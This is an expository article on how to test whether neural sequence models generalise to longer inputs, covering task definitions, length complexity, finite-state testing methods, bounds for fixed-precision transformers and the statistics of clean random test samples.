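# Testing length generalisation: why good scores on random long inputs are weak evidence

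## What a claim of length generalisation says

Length generalisation is the ability of a machine-learning model to stay correct on inputs longer than any in its training data. A model that learned addition from numbers of up to 20 digits generalises in length if it can also add numbers of 60 digits. Researchers study this ability mostly in transformers, the neural-network design behind large language models. It would be useful in practice because long training examples are rare. In *Exploring Length Generalization in Large Language Models*, Anil, Wu and colleagues (2022) plotted the lengths of proofs in an archive of formal mathematics and of solutions in a collection of maths problems, and found few long ones in either. Training on long inputs also takes more memory and computing time. A model that could learn a rule from short cases and apply it to long ones would largely avoid both problems.

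Researchers usually test length generalisation by training a model on short inputs and measuring the percentage of longer inputs it gets right. It is hard to say what a high percentage establishes, partly because "generalises in length" covers several claims of very different strength.

### Terms and example tasks

A model here is a program whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers. Training changes those numbers step by step until the program's outputs match the right answers on a set of examples, called the training data. The *training length* is the length of the longest input in the training data. The *target rule* is the function the model is supposed to compute at every length.

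Much of the research uses small artificial tasks, because anyone can write down the target rule and work out the right answer to any input.

The *parity* task is to decide whether a string of bits contains an odd number of ones. The string 0 1 1 0 1 has three, so the answer is "odd". A person can solve the task at any length by reading from left to right and remembering one bit, which flips at every 1.

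The *addition* task is to sum two long numbers. *Stabilizing Extrapolation in Looped Transformers via Learned Stochastic Stopping* (2026) uses binary numbers, such as 1011 + 0110 = 10001 (eleven plus six is seventeen). Here a carry starts in the second column from the right and continues to the front, so the first digit of the answer depends on digits far to its right.

In the *flip-flop task*, a model must recall the last bit written. *Exposing Attention Glitches with Flip-Flop Language Modeling* (Liu, Ash and colleagues, 2023) presents the task as a string of instructions, w (write), i (ignore) and r (read), each followed by a bit. In "w 0 i 1 i 0 r 0", the final 0 is right because the only bit written was 0. After "w 0 i 1 w 1 r", the right answer is 1.

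The *test distribution* is the rule for drawing the inputs used to test a model on any of these, including how their lengths are chosen. For parity, the rule might be to fix the length at 500 and flip a fair coin for each bit. An *i.i.d. sample* (independent and identically distributed) is a set of inputs drawn independently from one fixed distribution. A *counterexample* is an input on which the model and the target rule disagree.

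A *shortcut* is a different rule that agrees with the target rule on nearly all the inputs drawn in training or testing. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example. The target rule accepts a string if it is a block of zeros followed by an equally long block of ones. If the training set is every binary string of up to four bits, the rule "accept 01 and 0011, reject everything else" makes no mistakes on it. This shortcut wrongly rejects 000111 and every longer string of the same form. But only one of the 2<sup>500</sup> strings of length 500 has that form, so a test on uniformly random strings of that length would in practice never reveal the error.

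### Three claims under one name

Write f for the target rule, h for the rule that the trained model actually computes, and |x| for the length of an input x. Someone who reports that a model generalises in length could mean any of these:

- Low average error at one longer length. For a length n above the training length and a stated test distribution D<sub>n</sub>, the probability that h(x) ≠ f(x), with x drawn from D<sub>n</sub>, is at most some small ε.
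- No error up to a stated length. For every x with |x| ≤ N, h(x) = f(x).
- No error at any length. For every x whatsoever, h(x) = f(x).

Experiments nearly always measure average error. *Exact-Solution Volume and Length Generalization in Transformers* (2026) trains on lengths up to 51 and tests on random examples at lengths up to 511. *Recurrent Looped Transformer* (2026) scores each length on 256 addition pairs, or on 1,024 sequences for its other formal tasks. The work on stochastic stopping trains on problems shorter than 20 digits and summarises its results over every fifth length from 20 to 60. These results estimate the average at a few lengths, under the distribution that generated the examples.

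Theoretical definitions are often stricter. In *Non-Asymptotic Length Generalization*, Chen, Ma and Li (2025) count a learner as successful only if the rule it returns equals the target rule on every string of every length. Other definitions fall in between. *To Infinity and Beyond* (2025) requires error of at most ε at every length beyond some point, with a separate distribution stated for each length. *Understanding and Improving Length Generalization in Recurrent Models* (2025) covers lengths only up to a stated T, under a chosen distribution, and measures how well the model predicts the next symbol on average at each position.

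A negligible average error does not show that a model is correct on every input. Suppose a model computes parity correctly on every input except the string of 500 ones, so it does not compute parity at length 500. If the test strings are generated by fair coin flips, its average error at that length is 2<sup>−500</sup>, which no experiment will distinguish from zero.

Liu and colleagues think the difference matters outside mathematics. They count any flip-flop model below 100% accuracy as exhibiting a reasoning error because, they argue, small error rates are amplified when a larger computation relies on the same operation many times. This is the standard of an exact claim, but they can only measure the share of errors in a finite sample, so even a score of 100% does not prove the exact claim.

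### The tester chooses the long inputs

Suppose the training data for parity are coin-flip strings of up to 50 bits. The data contain no strings of 500 bits, so they give no information about what a typical one looks like. The tester may assume that it is also a series of coin flips, but long strings that are nearly all zeros, or that repeat one short block, fit the training data just as well.

Izzo, Nichani and Lee (2025) give an extreme example of this in *Quantitative Bounds for Length Generalization in Transformers*. All inputs up to some length use one set of symbols, and all longer inputs use only the remaining symbols. A model can then be perfect on the short inputs without having seen any of the symbols in the longer ones. Because the switch can happen at any length, no maximum training length guarantees low average error on longer inputs. They therefore call some assumption relating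 long inputs to short ones "inevitable".

They explicitly assume that each sequence is generated by drawing a set of symbol probabilities from one fixed distribution, then drawing every symbol independently with those probabilities, in the same way at every length. Under this assumption, they prove that if the outputs of two idealised one-layer transformers differ on average by at most ε at every length up to a certain bound, they differ on average by at most the order of √ε at any length. A companion theorem needs no assumption about the distribution, but it starts from the stronger premise that the two transformers agree to within ε on every input up to the bound.

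"I.i.d. at length 500" describes only how the test inputs relate to one another. The tester chooses how they relate to the training data. In the flip-flop task, that choice comes down to a few probabilities. Liu and colleagues train on strings of length 512 in which the first instruction is always a write and the last is always a read. Each instruction in between is a write with probability 0.1, a read with probability 0.1 and an ignore with probability 0.8. If the ignore probability is raised to 0.98, the model has to retain its bit across long runs of ignores. If it is lowered to 0.1, reads and writes come close together. All three settings yield i.i.d. samples of the same length, and Liu and colleagues built the test around the fact that a model can look perfect on one and err on another.

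The obvious choice of test inputs can make a test worthless. *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression* (2026) uses a variant of parity in which the right answer is "yes" if the letter a occurs an even number of times and at most 2k times. Almost every long string of a's and b's drawn by coin flip would contain far more than 2k a's, so a model that always answered "no" would score close to 100%. The paper instead picks its "no" cases evenly from strings with an odd count and strings with an even count that is too high, so checking only one of the two conditions is not enough. On that distribution, accuracy on longer strings was near perfect at k = 2 and 84.2% at k = 8. Length can also be defined in different ways. Anil and colleagues could count either all the bits in a parity string or only its ones, and the two definitions gave different tests.

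A standard theorem of learning theory can seem to offer a way round all this. Yang and colleagues state one version. Take a learner that picks the rule with the shortest description among those that fit m i.i.d. training examples. If the target rule has a description of k bits, then with probability at least 1 − δ the error of the chosen rule is at most

(k ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / m.

For a 100-bit rule, 10,000 examples and δ = 0.01, the bound is about 0.7%. But the theorem bounds error only on new draws from the distribution that produced the training examples. Inputs longer than the training length have probability zero under that distribution, so a rule could be wrong on every one of them and the bound would still hold.

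### Why a length test counts as evidence of an algorithm

An algorithm such as "read from left to right and flip at every 1" works at all lengths, but a memorised table or a trick tuned to strings of 10 to 20 bits does not. This makes testing on longer inputs appealing, and Chen and colleagues call length generalisation a natural test of whether a model has robustly learned the underlying pattern.

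Scores within the training range cannot show whether a model generalises to longer inputs. Anil and colleagues took four pretrained language models, with between 244 million and 64 billion parameters, trained them further on parity strings of 10 to 21 bits and tested them on strings of 3 to 40 bits. Accuracy was near perfect inside the training range but fell quickly outside it, and the larger models did little better. They also compared networks with the same design and training data that differed only in settings such as the learning rate. These networks had nearly the same loss within the training range but behaved very differently on longer strings.

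People draw conclusions from both failure and success on such tests. *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration* (2025) treats failure on longer inputs as a sign that the model never learned the algorithm and may be relying on shortcuts that work only at the trained lengths. *The Imitation Game* (2025) holds that successful length generalisation implies the model has extracted a structural pattern from the data. Its example is a model that trains on additions of 10 to 30 digits and still performs strongly at 30 to 50.

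Failure on long inputs is stronger evidence that a model lacks the right procedure than success is that it has one. But a model with the right procedure might still fail for an incidental reason, such as input positions that were never used in training. Anil and colleagues checked for this in models that write out their working, by padding short examples so that their token counts and positions matched those of long ones. The padding helped, but the models still failed on longer strings, so unfamiliar positions didn't fully explain the failure.

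A model can score well on long inputs without having learned the algorithm, because many other rules give the same answers on the inputs tested. Good scores at 30 to 50 digits do rule out a memorised table of sums, since no table from training would contain those numbers. But they do not rule out a procedure that passes a carry along for 20 columns and then drops it, unless the test contained longer carries. A length test supports "the model learned the algorithm" to the extent that the plausible rival rules would have failed on the same inputs, and the score alone does not show whether they would have.

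### Refuting and certifying

One counterexample refutes "no error at any length", and it also refutes "no error up to N" if its length is at most N. For the tasks here, anybody can check a counterexample with pencil and paper. Refuting a claim about average error takes a few more counterexamples, enough to put the error rate above ε.

This is not a problem when a model fails badly. In *On the "Induction Bias" in Sequence Models*, Ebrahimi, Defferrard and colleagues (2026) trained transformers and recurrent networks (which read one symbol at a time and carry forward a state of fixed size) to add up a list of integers modulo m, which is parity when m = 2 and the inputs are 0 and 1. They varied the modulus from 2 to 100, the maximum training length from 5 to 30, the mix of training lengths, and the amount of intermediate working the model saw. They then tested the models at twice the maximum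 training length, with scores scaled so that random guessing gets 0.

The transformers scored within a few hundredths of zero throughout. In many settings, especially when training supplied only final answers, the transformer had not learned the task even at the training lengths, so those scores are not evidence of a failure to generalise to longer inputs. Other scores are clear evidence of that failure, such as one for parity with the running totals written out after the input and training lengths spread evenly up to 20. There, a transformer needed only 744 examples to master the training lengths but scored 0.00 at length 40.

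A failure like that is easy to detect. A model that guesses at parity classifies 20 random bit strings in a row correctly about once in a million attempts, so 20 inputs would have been enough to reveal the failure, and almost any input distribution would have worked.

Ebrahimi and colleagues also have evidence about what went wrong. For addition modulo 5, they compared the data needed to train one model on all lengths up to 10 with the total needed to train a separate model for each length. When the running totals were written out, the single transformer needed about three and a half times as much data as the separate ones combined. This result is much more consistent with a network that learns each length in isolation than with one that has found a step it can repeat.

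In the same experiment, by contrast, the recurrent networks mostly scored 1.00 at double length when training gave the running total at each input symbol. A score of 1.00 is good evidence of low average error at that length, for integers drawn uniformly at random, but it doesn't show that a model makes no errors. The scores are rounded to two decimals, so on the usual linear scale a parity model that gets one string in 400 wrong would still score 1.00. There are also about 10<sup>18</sup> bit strings of length 60, and any test covers only a tiny fraction of them. A model that errs only on some family of strings that uniform drawing practically never produces would get the same score as a model with no errors.

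The design of a recurrent network gives an independent reason to favour the more charitable interpretation in this case. The network applies the same update at every step, so it has a natural way to apply one rule to inputs of any length. But this reason doesn't come from the score, which would look the same without it.

Correct answers on a finite set of inputs cannot establish that a model makes no error at any length unless the tester knows something about which rules the model could be computing. With that knowledge, a finite check is sometimes enough. The length complexity determines how long the tested inputs must be. It is the shortest length at which any two different rules of a given size are sure to disagree on some input.

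## Checking every input up to some length

There are 2<sup>n</sup> binary strings of length n. At a billion checks a second, a tester could check every string of up to 30 bits in about two seconds, and every string of up to 40 bits in 37 minutes. The 64-bit strings alone would take about 585 years. At a million checks a second, even the strings of up to 50 bits would take 71 years. Addition has more inputs at a given length, because each digit has ten possible values. There are 10<sup>20</sup> ordered pairs of numbers with up to ten digits, more than five times the number of 64-bit strings.

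Checking every input stops being practical at around 40 or 50 bits, and most claims of length generalisation concern longer inputs. Checking all shorter strings is still enough if the check goes up to the length complexity of the rules the model could be computing.

### Length complexity

The length complexity of a family of rules depends on how we measure the size of each rule, for example by the length of the shortest program for it. For every pair of different rules of size at most c, there is a shortest string on which the two disagree. The length complexity at size c is the length of the longest of these strings.

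Chen and colleagues used this quantity to study learning. Their idealised learner is given the right answer for every string up to some length and returns the smallest rule that fits. The target rule itself fits, so the learner never returns a larger one, and it only needs strings up to the length complexity at the target's size. A tester can't assume the model's rule is that small, because ordinary training does not search for the smallest rule that fits, and a trained network may compute something far more complicated than the target. The tester therefore needs a limit on the size of the model's rule as well as knowledge of the target.

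Gold proved in 1967 that a learner of this general kind eventually finds the target in almost any family of rules that a computer can list. His theorem gives no length by which this happens. Chen and colleagues showed that a computable limit on the length exists exactly when some program can decide whether two descriptions define the same rule. Given the limit, a program can decide this by comparing the two descriptions on every string up to that length. Conversely, a program that can decide sameness can be used to compute the limit for descriptions up to size c. It goes through all pairs of these descriptions, discards the pairs that define the same rule, finds the shortest string on which each remaining pair disagrees, and reports the length of the longest such string. Context-free grammars, which can describe nested brackets of any depth, have no computable limit because no program can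 decide whether two of them define the same set of strings.

### Finite automata

A finite automaton is a machine with a fixed number of states that reads an input one symbol at a time. Each symbol moves it to its next state, and the state it ends in determines the answer. Parity needs two states, "even so far" and "odd so far".

For automata with at most n states, Chen and colleagues give the length complexity as 2n − 2. To derive this bound, we pool the states of the two automata, at most 2n in total, and divide them into those that answer "yes" and those that answer "no". Then, in each round, we separate any states in the same group that the same next symbol sends to different groups. After k rounds, two states share a group only if they give the same answer for every continuation of up to k symbols. Once a round splits no group, no later round can. Since we start with two groups and can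 have at most 2n, the splitting ends within 2n − 2 rounds. If the two automata's starting states are still in the same group by then, no string of any length separates them.

The bound is exact for two-state rules. "The number of ones is odd" and "the last bit is 1" are both two-state rules, and they agree on the empty string, on 0 and on 1. They first disagree at length 2, on the string 10.

With ten states, the tester has to check all 524,287 strings up to length 18. A laptop could do that for a small model. With 50 states, the length is 98 and there are about 6 × 10<sup>29</sup> strings. If the target has n states and the model has at most m, the same argument gives a length of n + m − 2.

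### Covering transitions instead of strings

Before transformers existed, software engineers had found a way to avoid testing most of the strings. *Testing Software Design Modeled by Finite-State Machines* (Chow, 1978) describes this method, now called the W-method. The tester knows the target automaton, can restart the model before each test, and assumes that the model behaves like an automaton with at most m states.

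Suppose first that m equals n, the number of states in the target. For every state of the target, the tester picks a short string that leads to it, then adds each possible next symbol to that string so that the tests exercise every transition. To check whether the model has arrived in the right state, the tester appends each string from a small set W, chosen so that any two states of the target give different answers on at least one string in W.

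For parity, the empty string leads to "even" and the string 1 leads to "odd". The two states give different answers, so W needs only the empty string. The complete suite is the empty string, 0, 1, 10 and 11. A model that behaves like a two-state automaton and passes these five tests computes parity at every length. The rule "the last bit is 1" fails on 10.

If the model might have more states than the target, the tester must insert every string of up to m − n symbols between the transition and the final check, because any of these strings might be needed to reach an extra state. For binary inputs, the suite has at most (2n + 1)(n − 1)(2<sup>m−n+1</sup> − 1) strings. The figures below are for a target with ten states.

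| Assumed limit on the model's states | Length to check exhaustively | Strings up to that length | W-method strings, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 18 | 524,287 | 189 |
| 15 | 23 | 16.8 million | 11,907 |
| 20 | 28 | 537 million | 386,883 |
| 30 | 38 | 550 billion | 396 million |

The method needs far fewer strings than an exhaustive check when the limit is close to the size of the target. With a 50-state target and a 50-state limit, it needs at most 4,949 strings, while an exhaustive check would need 6 × 10<sup>29</sup>. The suite still grows exponentially, roughly doubling with each state added to the limit, so its size depends on how much more complicated than the target the model might be.

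It is hard to find a useful limit on the number of states in a neural network. A recurrent network that carries forward 100 numbers of 32 bits each is a finite automaton, but it can have up to 2<sup>3200</sup> states, which is far too many to test against. A tester who assumes 20 states instead is guessing what training produced, perhaps with support from an automaton extracted from the network. If the network has more than 20 states, the guarantee no longer applies.

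### Transformers that can count

Transformers do not carry forward a fixed-size state, so researchers describe their rules in other ways, such as with C-RASP, a small programming language based on counting. At each position in a string, a C-RASP program can count the positions so far that have some property, and compare weighted sums of such counts with a constant. For example, a one-line program can check whether a string has more a's than b's. A program of depth two can also count the positions at which such a comparison holds. Such a program can recognise brackets nested up to four deep by checking that the number of opening brackets so far minus the number of closing ones is between 0 and 4 at every position, and is 0 at the end.

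Chen and colleagues found computable limits for depth one and for a restricted kind of depth-two program. *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues, 2026) proved that the full language has no computable limit, even at depth two. The two results are compatible because the restricted programs leave out constants such as the 4 in the bracket example, and cannot recognise brackets of bounded depth.

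The proof uses Diophantine equations, which are polynomial equations whose solutions must be whole numbers. In 1900 Hilbert asked for a method to decide whether any given Diophantine equation has a solution, and Matiyasevich later completed the proof that no such method exists. Yang and colleagues turn each equation into a C-RASP program that accepts at least one string if the equation has a solution and none otherwise.

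They first break the equation into steps of the form x = c, x + y = z and x · y = z. Each variable's value is the number of times its letter occurs in the string. Addition is then easy to check, since the program compares the count of x plus the count of y with the count of z.

Multiplication takes more work because C-RASP cannot multiply two counts. The string has to lay the product out as equal blocks, and the program checks the blocks. With capitals as second copies of the letters, the string for 2 × 3 = 6 is

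xx zzyZZY zzyZZY zzyZZY.

The string contains two x's, three y's and six z's. At every y, the program checks that the z's exceed the Z's by exactly the number of x's, so each block of z's has length two. At every Y, it checks that the z's and Z's are equal in number again. Another condition keeps the letters in this order. Finally, the program joins the strings for all the steps with a separator and requires each variable to have the same count wherever it appears.

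Suppose we could compute, from a program's size, a length by which it must accept some string if it ever accepts one. We could then run the program on every string up to that length and decide whether the equation has a solution, which no algorithm can do in general. The length complexity of C-RASP therefore grows faster than any function a computer can calculate. The same is true of transformers that round their numbers everywhere except inside attention (the step that takes a weighted average over input positions), because they compute exactly the C-RASP rules.

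Knowing the target rule doesn't remove this problem, even when the rule is as simple as "reject everything". Deciding whether a C-RASP program matches that rule means deciding whether the program ever accepts a string, which Yang and colleagues proved is unsolvable in general. For programs of a given size, checking every string up to some length would suffice, because there are only finitely many such programs, but no general method can find that length. A tester who checks strings in order of length will eventually find a counterexample if one exists, but has no general way of knowing when it is safe to stop.

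### Fixed-precision transformers

If the transformer also rounds inside attention, every number comes from a fixed finite set, and the transformer can count only up to some threshold. Yang and colleagues showed that these fixed-precision transformers compute the same rules as a fragment of C-RASP without negative coefficients, and that this fragment has a computable length complexity.

Their upper bound comes from translating programs into a logic whose only operator for looking back tests whether something happened earlier in the string. The translation can make a program exponentially longer, but any formula in that logic that accepts some string accepts one whose length is at most polynomial in the formula's length. For any two programs P and Q, another program in the fragment accepts exactly the strings on which they disagree. If there are any such strings, the shortest is therefore at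 most exponentially long in the size of P and Q.

No better general bound is possible. Over an alphabet containing only a, the program "there are exactly n a's" accepts only the string of length n, so no shorter string distinguishes it from a program that rejects everything. Yet writing n in binary takes only about log<sub>2</sub> n digits. Yang and colleagues point out that a single transformer layer with p-bit numbers can recognise strings with at least 2<sup>p</sup> a's. At p = 16, that rule agrees with "reject everything" on every string shorter than 65,536 symbols. Checking every binary string up to that length would involve more than 2<sup>65,536</sup> strings.

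A tester needs to check only the inputs with short compressed forms. *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression* measures a string's length after compression, writing a run of 65,536 a's as the letter and a binary exponent. Measured this way, the shortest string that separates two different programs of the fragment has a length at most polynomial in their size. The number of strings to check is therefore exponential in the size of the programs, where the earlier bound was doubly exponential. These strings consist of short blocks repeated many times, and coin flips almost never produce them.

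The same paper uses the bound to explain why transformers generalise poorly on parity with at most k a's, even at modest k, although C-RASP has a program for it at every k. The program's size is polynomial in k, so the bound on the number of examples is exponential in k. For the rule "more than k a's", the program's size is polynomial in the number of digits of k, and the bound is only polynomial in k. This fits the experiments, in which transformers generalised much better on the second rule. But these are upper bounds, so they do not show that a learner needs that many examples.

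Yang and colleagues suggest that their results help explain why transformers generalise from length 50 to 150, or from 40 to 500, and then degrade. Their learner has every example up to a given length and fits them all perfectly, so a rule that is hard for it to learn perfectly should be at least as hard for ordinary training. But the argument concerns whichever two rules of a given size are hardest to tell apart. The rule that a network actually learns may be much easier to tell apart from the target, though the tester has no proof that it is.

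### From average error at one length to every greater length

*Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers* (Henry, Rizvi-Martel and Hahn, 2026) requires less than exact agreement, and its result is closer to what testers do. It compares two fixed-precision transformers, a "teacher" that computes the target rule and a "student" that stands for the trained model. Each gives an output at every position, and a mismatch anywhere in the string counts as an error.

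They construct an automaton from the two transformers. It reads the string and registers the first mismatch, and it never returns to a state it has left. A fixed-precision transformer can record that something has happened, or count how many times it has happened up to some maximum, and further input cannot undo the record. The automaton can therefore change state at most C times, however long the input is.

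If the student and teacher transformers agree on every string up to length C, they agree on all strings. In the shortest string on which they disagree, every symbol must change the automaton's state, because deleting a symbol that didn't would give a shorter string on which they still disagree. That string therefore has at most C symbols.

Henry and colleagues calculate two values that are each large enough, and take C to be the smaller:

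C<sub>0</sub> = r(L<sub>S</sub>D<sub>S</sub>p<sup>h<sub>S</sub>+1</sup> + L<sub>T</sub>D<sub>T</sub>p<sup>h<sub>T</sub>+1</sup>) + 1

C<sub>1</sub> = (rL<sub>S</sub> + s)! / ((rL<sub>S</sub>)! s!)

Here L is the number of layers, D the width of the network and h the width of one attention head. The subscripts S and T stand for student and teacher. The alphabet has s symbols, and each number in the network can take p values. The constant r is one more than the number of equal positive terms that attention can add before the sum may overflow. The first formula is better for deep networks and the second for wide ones. For a two-layer student on binary strings with r = 1,000, C<sub>1</sub> is already about two million, which is far too long to check exhaustively.

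The result on average error avoids that check. Let the inputs be uniform over all strings up to length K, and suppose the student errs on at most a fraction ε of them. If

K ≥ s(C + ln(1/ε) + √(ln²(1/ε) + 2C ln(1/ε))),

then the error is below 3ε for uniform strings up to any greater length. With binary strings, C = 100 and ε = 0.01, a K of 271 is enough.

The factor of 3 comes from adding two bounds, 2ε and ε. Until the automaton settles in a state it can never leave, at least one of the s symbols moves it forward, so a random symbol does so with probability at least 1/s. After K random symbols, the chance that it has not settled is at most ε. More than half of the binary strings up to length K have length exactly K, so the error at that length is less than 2ε. A longer string can contain a mismatch only if one occurred by position K or the automaton was still unsettled there. The first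 case has probability below 2ε, and the second adds at most ε.

Shorter tests support much weaker conclusions. For binary strings, let e be the error on strings up to length K, and let a be the probability of at least C heads in K fair coin flips. The proof by Henry and colleagues bounds the error at any greater length by 2e/a. If K is below C, a is zero and the bound gives no guarantee. If K equals C, every flip has to come up heads, so a is only 2^-C.

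The number of random examples needed to guarantee a given error also grows as 1/a. For C = 20, the requirement falls steeply with length:

| Length K | Chance a of at least 20 heads | Examples needed, relative to very long strings |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | about 1 in a million | about 1,000,000 times as many |
| 25 | 1 in 490 | 490 times |
| 30 | 1 in 20 | 20 times |
| 40 | 56% | 1.8 times |

In general, the sample size at K = C is of order s<sup>C</sup>, because only about one string in s<sup>C</sup> is sure to take the automaton to a settled state. If the strings are s times as long (K = sC), the tester needs at most 2/s<sup>C</sup> of that number. Making them longer still saves few further examples. Henry and colleagues constructed families of rules and input distributions for which the error can't fall much faster than the bound, so the trade-off between string length and sample size is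 not just an artefact of the proof.

### What Henry and colleagues tested

The theory describes idealised learners, such as one that draws random parameter settings until a network fits all the training examples. To test whether its predictions hold for ordinary training, Henry and colleagues trained standard 32-bit transformers on three kinds of task. The first was to detect whether a string starting with "a" contains at least k alternating blocks of "a"s and "b"s. The second was to detect whether all k letters of an alphabet have appeared. The third was to list which letters have followed the current letter earlier in the string.

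They ran each configuration with ten random seeds and kept only the networks that classified every training string correctly. They then tested these networks on 2,000 random strings, which in the main comparison were up to five times the training length. A string counted as correct only if the network was right at every scored position.

Harder versions of each task required longer training strings and more of them, as the theory predicts. Longer training strings also substantially reduced the number needed, so a few long strings often worked better than many short ones with the same total number of symbols. The size of the student mattered less than the bounds imply. Some points in the plots may come from only one network out of ten, because the others did not fit their training data. The experiments support the shape of the trade-off but not any particular value of C. Henry and colleagues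 say the constants are too large for realistic numerical predictions at full precision.

The assumptions limit how testers can use this work. The main theorem requires uniformly random inputs, though an extension allows other distributions if, for instance, every symbol keeps some minimum probability at every step, whatever came before. The transformers also lack positional encodings, the signals that mark each symbol's position in the input, which most practical models use. An extension to attention over a short recent window partly addresses this limitation, but the required length is much greater.

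More basically, the theorem applies only if some fixed-precision transformer of this kind can compute the target rule. This excludes two of the most common test tasks, parity and flip-flop. The proof depends on the rule's automaton never returning to an earlier state, but parity's automaton switches between "even" and "odd" for as long as the input lasts, and the stored bit in the flip-flop task can change from 0 to 1 and back any number of times.

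Where it does apply, it limits only the average error and does not exclude rare counterexamples.

### Without a limit on the model

All these guarantees assume a limit on the model's number of states, the length of its program, or the size and precision of its network. *Gedanken-Experiments on Sequential Machines* (Moore, 1956) showed that tests alone cannot establish such a limit, because for any machine and any finite set of tests, a different machine exists that gives the same results on all of them.

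It is easy to construct a model that passes every test up to some length and fails beyond it. Suppose a tester spends 1,200 years checking a parity model on every string of up to 64 bits. A machine that computes parity, counts the symbols, and reverses its answer once the count passes 64 would pass every test and be wrong on every longer string. An automaton needs only 131 states to do this. A computer program needs one extra line, and raising the threshold from 64 to a billion adds only a few digits to that line. This is also why length complexity can grow exponentially with program length.

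Networks can change behaviour in this way without anyone building a counter into them. Henry and colleagues describe a pair of two-layer transformers whose attention sums overflow after k terms. One outputs 1 from position 2 to position k + 1 and 0 after that. The other stores the early signal in its second layer and keeps outputting 1. The two agree on every string of up to k + 1 symbols and disagree on every longer one, and k grows in proportion to the number of values the networks can represent.

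A tester who reports that a model is correct at every length should therefore state the assumption behind the claim, for example "assuming that the model behaves like an automaton with at most 20 states". Readers can then judge whether that is plausible for the network tested.

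## What a clean random sample shows

A tester can put an upper bound on a model's average error by drawing inputs at random and counting the failures, even without knowing anything about how complex the model's rule is. This works for any model, as long as the tester fixes the model first and then draws the inputs independently from one test distribution.

### The 3/k rule

Suppose the model errs with probability p on an input from the test distribution. It then passes k independent tests in a row with probability (1 − p)<sup>k</sup>. The 95% bound is the error rate at which a clean result would have a probability of only 5%. Solving (1 − p)<sup>k</sup> = 0.05 gives

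p = 1 − 0.05<sup>1/k</sup>,

which is about 3/k, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3.

| Clean tests | Error rate below, with 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% |
| 2,000 | 0.15% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% |
| 3 million | 0.0001% (one in a million) |

By this rule, a perfect score on 256 addition pairs, the number *Recurrent Looped Transformer* used at each length, would still be consistent with an error rate of 1.2%. Making the bound ten times smaller takes ten times as many tests, though special methods can estimate very rare failures with fewer. For 99% confidence, the 3 in the rule becomes 4.6.

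"95% confidence" means that if the error rate were above the bound, a clean result would occur less than 5% of the time. The probability that the error rate is below the bound also depends on what was plausible before the test, so it is not necessarily 95%. Someone who has seen many similar models make rare errors should be less confident than someone who has not.

If some tests fail, the tester can calculate an exact Clopper-Pearson interval for the error rate. With x failures in k tests, the upper end is the error rate at which the probability of x or fewer failures is 2.5%. The lower end is the error rate at which the probability of x or more failures is 2.5%.

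| Failures in 1,000 tests | 95% interval for the error rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0025% to 0.56% |
| 2 | 0.024% to 0.72% |
| 5 | 0.16% to 1.16% |
| 10 | 0.48% to 1.83% |

### Several lengths at once

Most length tests report a score at each of several lengths. Suppose the true error rate is just over 0.3% at each of 20 lengths, and the tester runs 1,000 tests at each. Each length has about a 5% chance of showing no errors, which would lead the tester to wrongly conclude that its error rate is at most 0.3%. The chance of this happening for at least one of the 20 lengths is 1 − 0.95<sup>20</sup>, or 64%.

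To keep the chance of any false bound below 5%, the tester can allow only a 0.25% chance of a false bound at each length. The bound for a length with no failures in 1,000 tests is then 1 − 0.0025<sup>1/1000</sup>, or about 0.6%. Lowering the bound back to 0.3% takes about 2,000 tests at each length.

A tester can avoid the wider bound by deciding in advance to claim only that the error is below 0.3% at all 20 lengths, and to claim nothing if any test fails. If the error rate were higher at any length, the tests at that length would include a failure at least 95% of the time. But researchers usually plot a score for every length whatever the results are, and such a plot needs the wider bound.

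The 20,000 clean tests together also show that the error rate averaged over the 20 lengths is below 0.015%. But the errors could all be at one length, where the rate could be as high as 0.3%.

### What the bound leaves out

The bound applies to one distribution at the tested lengths, and it limits only the total probability of the inputs the model gets wrong. If a model makes no errors on a sample of 1,000 coin-flip strings of length 500, the bound still allows it to be wrong on about 10<sup>148</sup> strings of that length.

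A bound on the error rate under one distribution carries over to another only if the two are similar. If no input is more than c times as likely under the new distribution as under the old one, the new error rate is at most c times the old rate. In the flip-flop task, raising the probability of an ignore instruction from 0.8 to 0.98 makes a string with nothing but ignores between the first write and the last read more than 10<sup>20</sup> times as likely. A clean sample at 0.8 therefore gives no useful bound on the error rate at 0.98.

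Clean samples at lengths 60 and 70 put no limit on the error at length 65 or 700, unless something like the theorem of Henry and colleagues extends a bound on the average error to greater lengths. Drawing the lengths at random doesn't fully solve this. Suppose a model is wrong on every string of length 300 and right on all others, and the tester draws 1,000 strings with lengths spread evenly from 50 to 500. The error rate is 1 in 451, or 0.22%, and the sample has an 11% chance of containing no string of length 300.

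### Gorman and Sproat's number reader

A model can get a clean result on a very large set and then make errors on a smaller one, as Gorman and Sproat (2016) found in *Minimally Supervised Number Normalization*. They trained a recurrent network to turn numbers from one to a million into Russian words, which speech software must do before reading text aloud. Russian number words change with case and gender, so each input included a marker for the required form.

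The training set had 22 million examples. On a development set of 2.2 million, held out to monitor training, the network's error rate was 0%. On another 240,000 held-out items, it made a few mistakes, such as reading 9801 as 9701, with the right grammatical endings. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2018) retell the case in *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples* as a warning against relying on test-set performance.

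If both sets were random draws from the same pool, bad luck would be a poor explanation. Each error would have about a 10% chance of landing in the smaller set, so two errors would both land there about 1% of the time, and three about 0.1%.

The "0%" may be rounded. Gorman and Sproat measured errors per output word, and a rate of 0.004% would appear as 0.00% to two decimal places. That rate would mean at least 88 wrong words in the development set and would be consistent with the test result, which they give only as below 0.01%.

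The two sets may also have differed in difficulty. The range contains only a million numbers, so 22 million distinct examples must include the same numbers in many grammatical forms. Most numbers in the development set had therefore probably appeared in training with other endings. If the test set contained more numbers that were new to the network, it was harder. The developers may also have used the development set to decide when to stop training or which version to keep, which would partly explain a clean result there.

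These explanations are hard to separate without the data. In any case, 9801 is no longer than the numbers in training, so the network made this mistake without having to generalise to a greater length.

The same paper has a smaller example of overlap between training and test data. Another network scored 100% on 1,000 random numbers, which would ordinarily give an upper bound of 0.3% on its error rate. But 56% of those numbers were also in its training data, and the other 440 give a weaker bound of 0.7% for numbers it had not seen.

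### From 50 steps to 10,000

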